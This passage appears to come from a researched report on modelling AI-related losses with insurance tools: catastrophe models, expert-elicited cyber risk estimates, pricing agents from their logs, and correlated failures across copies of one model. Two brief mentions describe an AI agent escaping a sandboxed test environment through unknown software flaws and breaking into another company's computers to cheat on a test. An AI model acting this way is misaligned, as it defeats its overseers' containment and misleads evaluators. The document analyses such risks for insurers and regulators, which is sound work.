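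Checking that test queries resemble real ones doesn't solve this either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their highest scores. In their example, only two in every N queries are of the riskier kind, where N is the number of queries in the deployment. In a deployment of a million queries, that is two queries, too few to noticeably change an average.

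A developer can protect against a limited mismatch by assuming that risky queries are, say, at most 20 times as common in deployment as in the test population. To forecast the worst of a million real queries, it would then extend the line to 20 million. But the developer has to base the 20 on what it knows about its users, and if the test population contains no queries of some risky kind, there may be no multiple large enough.

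## What would a catastrophe model of AI harm contain?

Property insurers' records have also lacked the events that mattered most. Until 1989 no disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion, according to Churney and Ma (2012). In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew struck southern Florida. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) says the industry first expected losses of around $5 billion. The final figure was $15.5 billion, and at least 11 insurers failed. Within hours of landfall, a small firm called Applied Insurance Research (AIR) had estimated that losses could exceed $13 billion. Its estimate came from a catastrophe model, a simulation that combines possible events with the property in their path.

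### Why past claims misled insurers

AIR's founder, Karen Clark, had already argued to actuaries in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986) that severe events are too rare to give a reliable average, and that too much changes between them. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some researchers thought the same earthquake in 1985 could cost more than $30 billion, far more than inflation alone would explain, because there was so much more to destroy.

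The same thing had happened in Florida. *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) pointed out that Andrew was about as strong as Hugo, which had hit South Carolina three years earlier. But Andrew struck one county with more than half as many people as the whole state of South Carolina. Florida had seen few hurricanes for about 20 years while its coastal population grew, so claims from those years reflected both good luck and a smaller population.

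Past claims may also overstate future losses just after a large hurricane, according to NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a guide for US state insurance regulators. In California, the Northridge earthquake of 1994 ended the practice of assessing earthquake risk from past losses alone.

### From simulated storms to a loss curve

A catastrophe model has four main parts: a catalogue of possible events, the exposure, a vulnerability curve that converts an event's intensity into damage, and the terms of the insurance policies. Clark's hurricane model worked as follows:

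1. Draw the number of hurricanes in a year from a distribution fitted to the 113 that struck the United States between 1900 and 1985.
2. Give each storm a landfall point, air pressure, size, speed and direction, using distributions fitted to past storms.
3. Calculate the wind speed in every zip code the storm crosses.
4. Use engineering studies to estimate the share of a building's value that such a wind destroys, allowing for its age and construction.
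5. Multiply by the insured value in each zip code, add up the year's losses, and start another year.

Later models also apply each policy's deductible and limit. Clark simulated 2,000 years. Dividing the total loss by the number of years gives the average, or expected, annual loss. Sorting the years by loss gives the exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's loss is above any given amount. For an invented insurer covering $7.2 billion of property, the average was $9 million a year, but one year in ten cost more than $24 million and one in a hundred more than $118 million. The $118 million figure rests on the 20 worst simulated years. The historical record covered only 86 years, and the property changed throughout that time.

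### Three invented AI events

The arithmetic works just as well for AI. Suppose a very small catalogue contains three events, with rates and losses chosen purely for illustration:

| Invented event | Rate per year | Loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes customer-service agents pay wrong refunds | 0.1 | $50 million | $5 million |
| A leading model is unavailable for several days | 0.02 | $1 billion | $20 million |
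| An AI coding tool spreads malicious code to its users | 0.005 | $20 billion | $100 million |

The average annual loss is the sum of the last column, $125 million. If the events occur independently at a combined rate λ, the chance of none in a year is e^(−λ). Events of $1 billion or more have a combined rate of 0.025, so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.025) ≈ 2.5%

The same calculation gives an 11.8% chance of at least one event of any size and a 0.5% chance of the $20 billion event. These points form an occurrence exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a single event exceeds a given loss, while an aggregate curve shows the chance that the year's total does. The chance that a single event costs more than $1 billion is 0.5%, but the chance that the year's total exceeds $1 billion is 0.7%, because a $1 billion event plus any other event in the same year is enough.

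The rarest event contributes 80% of the average annual loss. If its true rate is ten times lower than assumed, the average falls to $35 million, and if it is ten times higher, the average rises to $1,025 million. Narrowing this range from experience would take a very long time, because even at the higher rate, 0.05 a year, there is a 61% chance of seeing no such event in ten years. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take about 60 years without an event.

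The 1-in-200-year loss is even more sensitive. With the rates in the table, it is about $2 billion. Raising the rarest event's rate from 0.005 to 0.0051, a difference too small for any expert to defend, makes it $20 billion, because the annual chance of that event then passes 0.5%.

### Catalogues without rates

The most developed catalogue of AI events comes from CyberCube, which sells catastrophe models to cyber insurers. Its 2026 report *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts AI losses into six families and illustrates each with incidents.

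| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | A model's design or training creates legal liability | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | Someone relies on a wrong answer | Deloitte's partial refund for a A$440,000 government report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | An AI system takes a harmful action | An OpenAI agent that broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test |
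| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million jury award against Tesla after a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or trick it | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model that many firms rely on fails or disappears | The US government's forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 for several weeks |

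This is a useful checklist, especially for insurers whose existing policies may cover AI losses without mentioning them, but it lacks the yearly rates and modelled losses of an event catalogue. Most of the incidents also caused losses at only one company each. Insurers could handle losses like Deloitte's with ordinary frequency and severity models once there are enough of them. A catastrophe model is for events that affect many policyholders at once, mainly those in the last family and some attacks, such as self-spreading malware.

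The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the underwriting businesses at Lloyd's, London's specialist insurance market, surveyed its members on 65 scenarios it drew up in 2025, including a satellite collision and a smart thermostat that damages fine art. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, but only four scenarios received enough answers for it to report results.

| Scenario | Viability (out of 5) | Magnitude (out of 5) | Product |
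|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives wrong advice to a professional firm's clients | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction takes systems down | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A defective product designed or made by AI leads to a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The product resembles frequency times severity, but viability mostly reflects whether firms already use AI in the way described, and magnitude is the share of a typical policy's limit that one loss would use up. The highest possible score is only 25 times the lowest, while the losses in the three-event example differ 400-fold. The magnitude score also leaves out how many policies the same event would hit. The Lloyd's Market Association dropped two entries about many such losses adding up. It kept one about a systemic failure of automated vehicles, but that was not among the four it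 could report.

Respondents found the questions hard because insurers have few AI claims and rarely know how their customers use AI. The association describes the scores as opinions, and they are probably most useful as a guide to what underwriters worry about.

Stress tests avoid the need for the missing rates by assuming that the event has already happened. Lloyd's requires every syndicate (a group that underwrites there) to estimate its losses from a fixed set of *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, then adds up the estimates. The compulsory set for 2026 includes a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake and cyber risks, but nothing specific to AI. The cyber scenarios are a cloud outage, a power outage and a major malware attack. CyberCube designed them with Lloyd's and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, and also sells software that runs them, so agreement between its models and the Lloyd's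 results would not be independent confirmation.

An AI version would be easy to write. Lloyd's could specify that a leading model gives corrupted answers for three days, and ask each syndicate which of its policies would pay. That could reveal accumulation, the build-up of policies exposed to one cause, without anyone guessing how likely the event is. The weakness is the choice of events. Some insurers ran a few set scenarios in the 1980s. Churney and Ma, who worked for AIR and so had a rival product to promote, say this made them overlook other events that could cost as much or more, and Hurricane Andrew supports their point.

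### Who uses the model, and for what?

A hurricane modeller needs the address, construction and value of each building. An AI modeller would need to know which firms use which model, for which tasks, and what authority they give it. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan of a company's systems can show that it "uses Claude", but not easily what for. A firm that uses Claude to tidy up emails and one that lets it approve payments could look identical. Questionnaires help a little, but the answers soon go out of date, and the researchers expect even honest ones to be wrong or incomplete.

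They conclude that insurers will need to observe customers more often, from inside their systems and with their consent. CyberCube could presumably sell that service, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the survey respondents at Lloyd's, who had nothing to sell the association, reported the same lack of information. Developers could supply some of it because they have records of how customers use their models, but those records wouldn't show how much money depends on each answer.

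Vulnerability is easiest to model for outages. Georgiou (2024), in *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling*, describes a model that the insurer Beazley and the reinsurance firms Munich Re and Gallagher Re built together. For a firm whose systems go down, it uses

lost profit = daily revenue × share of revenue lost × gross margin × days of outage

If a firm with revenue of $1 million a day and a 40% margin loses half its revenue during a five-day outage, it loses $1 million in profit. The length of the outage plays the same role here as wind speed does in a storm model. Even here the inputs are weak, because there is little systematic data on how much revenue firms lose when their systems fail.

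Wrong advice and harmful decisions have no accepted scale of intensity. AI evaluation could help most here. Testers can plant the same malicious instruction in the documents that a hundred different agents read, then count how many obey it and record what each could reach. Engineers can't repeat a hurricane in this way. Like a vulnerability curve, the experiment would estimate the damage given the event, but it would not show how often attackers plant such instructions.

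Policy terms matter to an insurer, but an estimate of harm to society should leave them out. The joint model ignores failures of public utilities and most acts of war because cyber policies usually exclude them. Its worst scenario costs insurers about $35 billion. Georgiou also cites a Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a major payments system, with economic losses of $3.5 trillion over five years. The hundredfold gap shows how far an insured loss can be from the total harm, though it doesn't measure how much goes uninsured because the two scenarios are different.

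### Cyber models as a precedent

Cyber insurers have had to build catastrophe models without a catastrophe to fit them to. In 2023 Guy Carpenter ran its own policy data through models from three vendors, CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. Insurance Insider ILS's *Cyber models view of risk not necessarily converging* reports that the estimates of the global insured loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200-year event and from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for a 1-in-50-year event. The models disagreed more about the less extreme event, for which the highest estimate was 4.4 times the lowest, compared with 2.1 times for the more extreme one.

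Hurricane modellers disagree too. Estimates of what Hurricane Andrew would cost insurers today run from $70 billion to $100 billion, according to Insurance Journal, and a direct hit on Miami could cost more than $200 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to the cyber vendors, because the Andrew estimates are for a storm whose track and strength are known, while the cyber estimates also include disagreement about which events are possible and how often they happen.

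More data has not clearly made the cyber models converge. Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens* (2023) found that results were "gradually converging over time". All three vendors then updated their models, and Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) reported that modelled losses were not necessarily converging. It added that the part of the disagreement that depends on which types of cover a policy includes would probably shift as vendors reacted to recent events. Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn* reports a later analysis in which the estimate of that loss had risen 38% in a year, though some of the rise may simply reflect growth in the amount of cover sold.

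Much of the uncertainty in the joint model comes from the footprint, the share of firms that an attack disrupts. The model calculates it by multiplying the success rates of four steps: getting in, gaining control, spreading and doing damage. Suppose experts put these at 40%, 50%, 50% and 50%, which gives a footprint of 5%. If every rate is really 1.5 times as high, the footprint is about 25%, and the loss is about five times as large. The builders chose the footprint by expert judgement, and say that nobody can objectively assign a probability to their scenarios. They found it "somewhat reassuring" that their losses were similar in size to the extreme losses in commercial models. That is weak evidence, because there has been no large cyber catastrophe on which to base the commercial models either.

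On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was only a partial test of the model, because the joint project had covered only malware and this event had no attacker. The model's builders responded with a guide to adapting it. Users could set three of the four steps to 100%, since the update only had to arrive, and then choose their own footprint, outage times and costs.

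This flexibility is convenient, but a user who can change the main inputs afterwards can reproduce almost any loss, so the outage didn't really test the model. It did show which details matter in a moderate event. The update went out during the working day in Asia, and a fix was available before American offices opened. A few hours' difference could have made the disruption much more expensive. Many cyber policies also pay only after a waiting period, typically 10 to 12 hours in Beazley's experience. The model leaves this out because it hardly matters in an extreme event, but it could determine whether insurers pay anything for a short outage.

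The outage is a closer precedent for AI than most malware is, because AI developers also send updates to many customers at once. It confirmed that one ordinary mistake in such an update can cause widespread disruption. One event isn't enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen or how much larger the next outage could be.

### What limits a storm

Clark could simulate storms that had never happened because physics limits what a hurricane can do. For example, the square of the wind speed is proportional to the difference in air pressure between the storm's centre and its edge. Meteorologists set upper and lower bounds for each storm variable, and the program redrew any value outside them. The meteorologists relied partly on judgement, but they were judging a well-studied process that Clark could treat as stable over time.

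Geography also let her fill gaps in the record. Some stretches of coast had no hurricanes in 86 years, but she didn't assume that they never would. She estimated the rate for each 50-mile stretch from a weighted average of 11 neighbouring ones, which is reasonable because adjoining coasts face the same ocean. Nobody has an equivalent map of AI failures that would place an unseen event between two familiar ones and justify assuming it is about as common.

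People set the limits on AI systems. If 1,000 customers each let an agent spend at most $10,000 a day, wrong payments can't exceed $10 million a day while the limit holds. Modellers should use such caps, which are much more informative than a guess about the worst case. However, software limits can fail, unlike the physical limits on a hurricane. The OpenAI agent that broke into another company's computers had started in a test environment without internet access, and escaped by finding software flaws that nobody knew about.

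Even a hurricane model's final curve cannot be checked directly. Clark acknowledged in 1986 that there were no data to compare it with, so she proposed testing the assumptions separately, by checking whether simulated storms resembled real ones and whether damage estimates matched real damage. Modellers of AI harm could test their vulnerability estimates in the same way and check exposure against developers' records. But they have nothing like Clark's 113 storms to check the events and their rates against, so for now they must rely on expert judgement for both.

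A developer or regulator can make some decisions without a full set of rates. Suppose a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve the loss from the $20 billion event. It would save $10 billion each time the event happened, so on average it pays for itself if the event happens more than once in 500 years. The developer or regulator then only has to judge whether the rate is above or below 0.002 a year, instead of picking a single value between 0.0005 and 0.05.

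## How can a test score be turned into an expected loss?

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, also relies on expert judgement, in its case to link a model's benchmark scores to the damage people could do with it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
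2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, mostly from past data.
4. Pick a benchmark that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change if AI could solve harder and harder tasks in that benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

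*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

### One scenario without AI

The scenario they describe most fully involves ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Groups of about ten criminals attack firms with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Without AI, the estimate is

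expected yearly loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

= 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The researchers build each input from a chain of estimates. They start from about 700 criminal groups of all sizes and assume that 200 have ten members. Of these, they assume 40% attack firms of this size, 40% of those use the method in the scenario, and 29% of those get in the same way. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. An attack has to get through nine steps, each with at least a 50% chance of success, and the chance of getting through all nine is 6.4%.

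The researchers checked the plausibility of the result by calculating what the criminals would earn. If everyone in the business made as much per person as these groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the actual figure for 2024 at $813 million. The similarity is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and most of the rest is the cost of recovery. The number of groups in the scenario also cancels out of the calculation, so the check can't narrow the range of 1 to 40 groups.

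### Adding AI

The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (which uses real software flaws). They ordered the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how many groups would attack and how often they would succeed.

The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The researchers used a modified Delphi process, in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again.

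This took so much work that the nine experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to play five kinds of security specialist. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario for comparison, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Converting a benchmark score into a "hardest task" is imprecise. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

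The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies them. After 100,000 repetitions with Claude's answers, the yearly loss in the ransomware scenario was:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

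The $103 million and the $102 million without AI were calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely value of each factor, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying Claude's most likely values in the same way gives about $258 million, 2.5 times the loss without AI. Most of the increase comes from the chance of success, which rises from 6.4% to 11% because small improvements at several steps multiply.

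The nine human experts estimated a much larger increase in loss from AI than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the experts are right, the table understates the risk.

The AI of 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. The researchers think the decreases are partly due to Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the ones it started from. This cut off the high values and lowered the average. An overconfident estimator can therefore make AI appear to reduce risk.

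All of these figures assume that criminals have full use of the AI and that defenders don't respond.

### How four uncertain factors combine

The interval for AI as of October 2025 is very wide. Its upper end is about 199 times its lower end. Most of that width comes from multiplying four factors that are each uncertain:

| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
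| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8.3 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 6.6 |

(Recovery cost stands in for all the damage here, since it is the largest part.) If the errors are independent and each factor roughly follows a lognormal curve, the squares of the logarithms of the ratios add up. For the ratio R of the total,

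(ln R)² = 2.74² + 2.12² + 3.54² + 1.89² ≈ 28.1

R ≈ e^5.3 ≈ 200

The simulation gave almost exactly this result. The interval is narrower because the errors are independent, so an estimate that is too high for one factor is often offset by one that is too low for another. If all four errors always went in the same direction, the ratios would multiply, and the upper end would be about 29,000 times the lower end.

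Errors in estimating the factors could easily go in the same direction, because someone who overestimates what AI can do will probably overestimate its effect on every factor. Taking all the factors from one expert at a time accounts for this, but not for a mistake that all the experts share.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to propose common risk limits for AI companies. They acknowledge that they don't account for correlation between the stages of an attack. They chose their own illustrative values for cyber attacks, and judged the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

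A wide interval also raises the expected loss. If the total followed a lognormal distribution with the simulated 5th and 95th percentiles, its average would be about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value. Much of that average comes from the high values, which the experts know least about.

The $1.75 billion figure reflects how unsure the estimators are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so it is not a 1-in-20-year loss. Murray and colleagues say that modelling the rare, very large losses separately would probably be more accurate, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

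### Which experts to believe

The simulation gives every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by performance. Alongside the real questions, experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. They give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each seed question.

A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 90% of the true answers, with equal numbers above and below the middle estimates. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies this score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

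Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Expert A's ranges contain eight of the true answers, split evenly above and below A's middle estimates. One of the other answers falls below A's range and one above, which gives A a calibration score of 0.83. Expert B's ranges contain only four of the answers, with three below the range and three above, which gives B a score of 0.002. Even if B's narrower ranges gave B twice A's information score, A would get more than 200 times as much weight.

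In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies by holding back some of the seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on a combined measure of calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on the held-back questions. This is good evidence that experts differ in skill, but it comes from questions with known answers, and the organisers wanted the experts' judgement on questions without them.

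The nine security experts answered no seed questions. Instead, the researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when they disagreed more with the group. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8, depending on the expert, and averaged 0.38. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate, because the whole group could be wrong.

People are often overconfident about extreme values. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, students gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer, but more than 40% of the answers fell outside those ranges. Asking experts to state their own confidence, as the SaferAI researchers did, is meant to reduce this overconfidence, but nobody can check whether it worked for AI catastrophes because none has happened.

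Organisers could ask seed questions about next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of ransomware attacks next year. The answers would help identify careless experts, but ten ordinary questions are almost no test of how well someone judges a one-in-a-thousand event. Adding experts doesn't solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for probability distributions of the severity of AI harms over five years, but even a panel that large averages out only individual quirks, not a shared misconception. Language models could answer thousands of seed questions for little money, but the answers would have to be absent from their training data.

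### Numbers people can argue with

The main defence of putting numbers on such uncertain quantities is that people can then see exactly where they disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts identifying the main sources of uncertainty and expert disagreement as one of the benefits. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong, but Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, people know the model needs reviewing.

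In the ransomware scenario, for example, a survey by the security company Sophos put the average ransom payment for firms of this size at $106,000. The researchers treated that figure as a median and scaled it up to a mean of $550,000. A reader who thinks $106,000 was already the mean can use that figure instead. Because only about 30% of victims pay, this lowers the damage per attack by just 16%, from $815,000 to $682,000. The choice matters much less than the number of groups, since raising that from 10 to 40 would quadruple the loss.

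Explicit numbers also make mistakes easier to catch. In one test, Murray and colleagues altered three of a model's twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the model to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that one reviewer could spot planted errors in a field he knew well, but not that the other nine values were right.

The objection is that numbers look more certain than they are. The results list the most likely yearly loss as 103297672.4354 dollars, a figure given to a hundredth of a cent, even though the top of the interval around it is 200 times the bottom. Yu and colleagues warn that even well-calibrated benchmark failure rates may give false assurance if they obscure the conditions that real-world safety depends on. Once a figure appears in a safety report or a regulation, readers may forget the interval and the assumptions behind it.

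Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. That is sensible because an error that affects both sides of a comparison largely cancels out. If the true number of groups is 30 instead of 10, the loss triples both with and without AI, and the ratio stays the same. But a rule against releasing any model that adds more than $1 billion a year in expected damage would need the absolute figure, which is much less certain.

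### Pricing an agent from its logs

An AI agent's log gives more direct evidence than a benchmark score because it records every action the agent takes. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the expected loss of each run from its log, the task and the customer. The customer matters because the same command can be harmless on test data and very expensive in a live financial system. The dollar figures come from fixed rules that anyone can inspect or replace.

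The rules score each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the run it happens and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The first of these multiplies the other four, so an action that only reads files scores zero. The score for the whole run is

R = 0.6 × average action score + 0.4 × expected shortfall of the action scores

and the chance of a loss is

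p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The expected loss is p times the expected damage. The full formula also subtracts the deductible, caps the payout, and reduces the claim if the customer bears a share or the cause is unclear.

In one example, an agent repairs code and then updates a company's live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.08 and the database update scores 0.62, for an average of 0.07. Taking 0.62 as the expected shortfall (ES) gives an R of 0.29 and a 22% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, the sum of 1.05 times the expected loss, 30% of the loss's 95% ES, and a $50 fee.

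The rules are explicit enough for readers to find problems in them, and small choices in the rules change these figures a great deal. The example calculates the ES of the scores from the single worst action, but elsewhere the paper uses the worst fifth, which would be two of the ten actions. Using two would reduce the chance of loss to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The paper's 95% ES for the loss, $18,327, also looks too low. If there is a 22% chance of losing $29,200 on average, the worst 5% of cases must average at least $29,200, which would raise the original premium to at least $15,600.

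Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims to test the method on, so they simulated 25,000 runs for four kinds of customer. Charging every customer of a product the same price missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while pricing from traces missed it by $569. That improvement is weak evidence about real losses, because they drew a failure probability for each run, generated the action scores from it, and then compared the prices with that same probability multiplied by an assumed damage.

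The result was weaker on real traces. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the logs reached 68%. Failing a coding task is also not the same as causing a loss. For 1,000 real traces, the researchers calculated that human review of about the riskiest 19% would cut the 95% ES by 72%, but they used their own rules to assign the losses.

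In an expert audit of 300 traces, the reviewer left 295 labels unchanged, but had seen the suggested labels first, which makes agreement more likely. The reviewer fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases. The researchers also checked their categories of loss against 10,037 cyber incidents and their dollar amounts against 31 public cases. These checks make the rules more plausible, but they don't measure how often agents cause losses.

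Even so, trace-based pricing should be easier to correct than the cyber models, because agents that do the same narrow job can produce thousands of comparable runs. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with such defined roles and exclude general-purpose agents. If 1% of 10,000 runs caused a loss, an insurer would have about 100 losses, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 20% and to replace the constants 3 and 6 in the formula with fitted values. The insurer would still know little about the largest losses, since the tail index was very uncertain even when McNeil estimated it from 109 large fires.

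## What happens when copies of one model fail together?

An insurer that has seen 100 losses in 10,000 agent runs can estimate the loss rate to within about 20%, but only if the runs fail independently. If the runs all use one model, a single fault can cause many of the losses, and the 10,000 runs may provide no more information than 100 independent ones. The insurer would then hardly know the loss rate, and pooling customers would protect it much less from a bad year.

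### Counting independent risks

Suppose N customers have losses with the same variance, σ², and each pair of losses has the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the losses have no tendency to occur together, and a correlation of 1 means that they always do. The variance of the average loss combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N²

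= (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The average of n independent losses has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent units:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten agents with ρ = 0.68 count as 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent agents. A million copies with ρ = 0.01 count as about 100. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so beyond a certain size adding customers hardly reduces the risk.

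A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice. In the pool of 10,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of losing 100, it means that if one customer has a loss, any other given customer has a 2% chance of one instead of 1%. Yet the standard deviation of the total rises from 1,000 to about 10,000, which is as large as the expected total. Even in a pool of a million customers, the standard deviation would still be about as large as the expected total, compared with 1% of it if the losses were independent.

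### One correlation, several tails

The formula for n uses only the average correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine how bad the worst years are. The table shows the same pool of 10,000 with four patterns of loss. All four have an expected total loss of 10,000, and the last three have a correlation of 0.01.

| Pattern | 1-in-200-year loss | 1-in-20,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 12,600 | 14,000 |
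| Good and bad years (almost nobody has a loss in half of all years, and 2% do in the other half) | 23,000 | 25,000 |
| Gaussian copula | 58,000 | 130,000 |
| A rare shared fault (everybody has a loss about one year in 10,000) | 12,500 | 1,000,000 |

At the 1-in-200-year level, the rare shared fault looks as safe as independent failures. Even the 95% expected shortfall is lower for the shared fault (about 14,000) than for good and bad years (about 22,000), although that measure revealed the much more common shared fault in the earlier two-deployment example.

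A copula is a function that joins the distributions of separate losses into one joint distribution. For two losses X and Y, with distributions F and G,

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F and G describe each loss on its own, and the copula C describes how the losses depend on each other. An analyst can therefore keep the same estimate for each customer while trying different assumptions about joint losses. The Gaussian copula links the losses as if each were determined by a normally distributed variable and those variables were correlated.

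Tail dependence measures how often extreme losses coincide. It is the chance that one loss is in its worst share s of outcomes, given that another is in its own worst share s, as s shrinks towards zero. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, this chance is about 13% for the worst 1% of outcomes and 5% for the worst 0.1%, and it keeps falling to zero. A t copula has heavier joint tails. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (the setting that controls its tails), the chances are about 29% and 26%, and they never fall below 25%. Ordinary data would hardly distinguish the two copulas, because they differ mainly in outcomes that few datasets contain.

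Before 2008, banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to estimate how many loans in a pool would default together. David Li had proposed it for credit risk in 2000, and its convenience was that a single correlation could describe the whole pool. Then house prices fell across the United States, and far more borrowers defaulted at once than the models had allowed for. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's had put the five-year chance of default at 0.12% for the top-rated securities built from such pools, and about 28% of them defaulted. The copula had let analysts extend a correlation estimated in good years to a crisis, with no data on whether it would still hold. They had also underestimated how often individual borrowers would default.

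AI modellers could easily repeat this. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions, which have a fixed price but varying use. In a simulation of 10,000 independent subscribers, the expected weekly cost was about $300,000 and the 99% value at risk was only 3% higher. But an update that made every task use 20% more computation would add about $60,000 a week. Gomes suggests modelling such shared shocks with copulas, but notes that there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes from which to estimate tail dependence. Data on cloud outages and faulty model updates could serve as substitutes. Until better data exist, the choice of copula is a guess about the tail, so analysts should show results for several.

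### Do models make the same mistakes?

Copies can fail together because they share a fault, because a supplier they all rely on stops working, or because one copy's failure spreads to others. Researchers have studied shared faults most, usually by giving several models the same questions.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated runs of four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions covered common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Two runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average for two different models was 0.40, and at that correlation ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents.

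The researchers also had copies of Llama trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet represents the group's estimate. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent (70%). The effective number of agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

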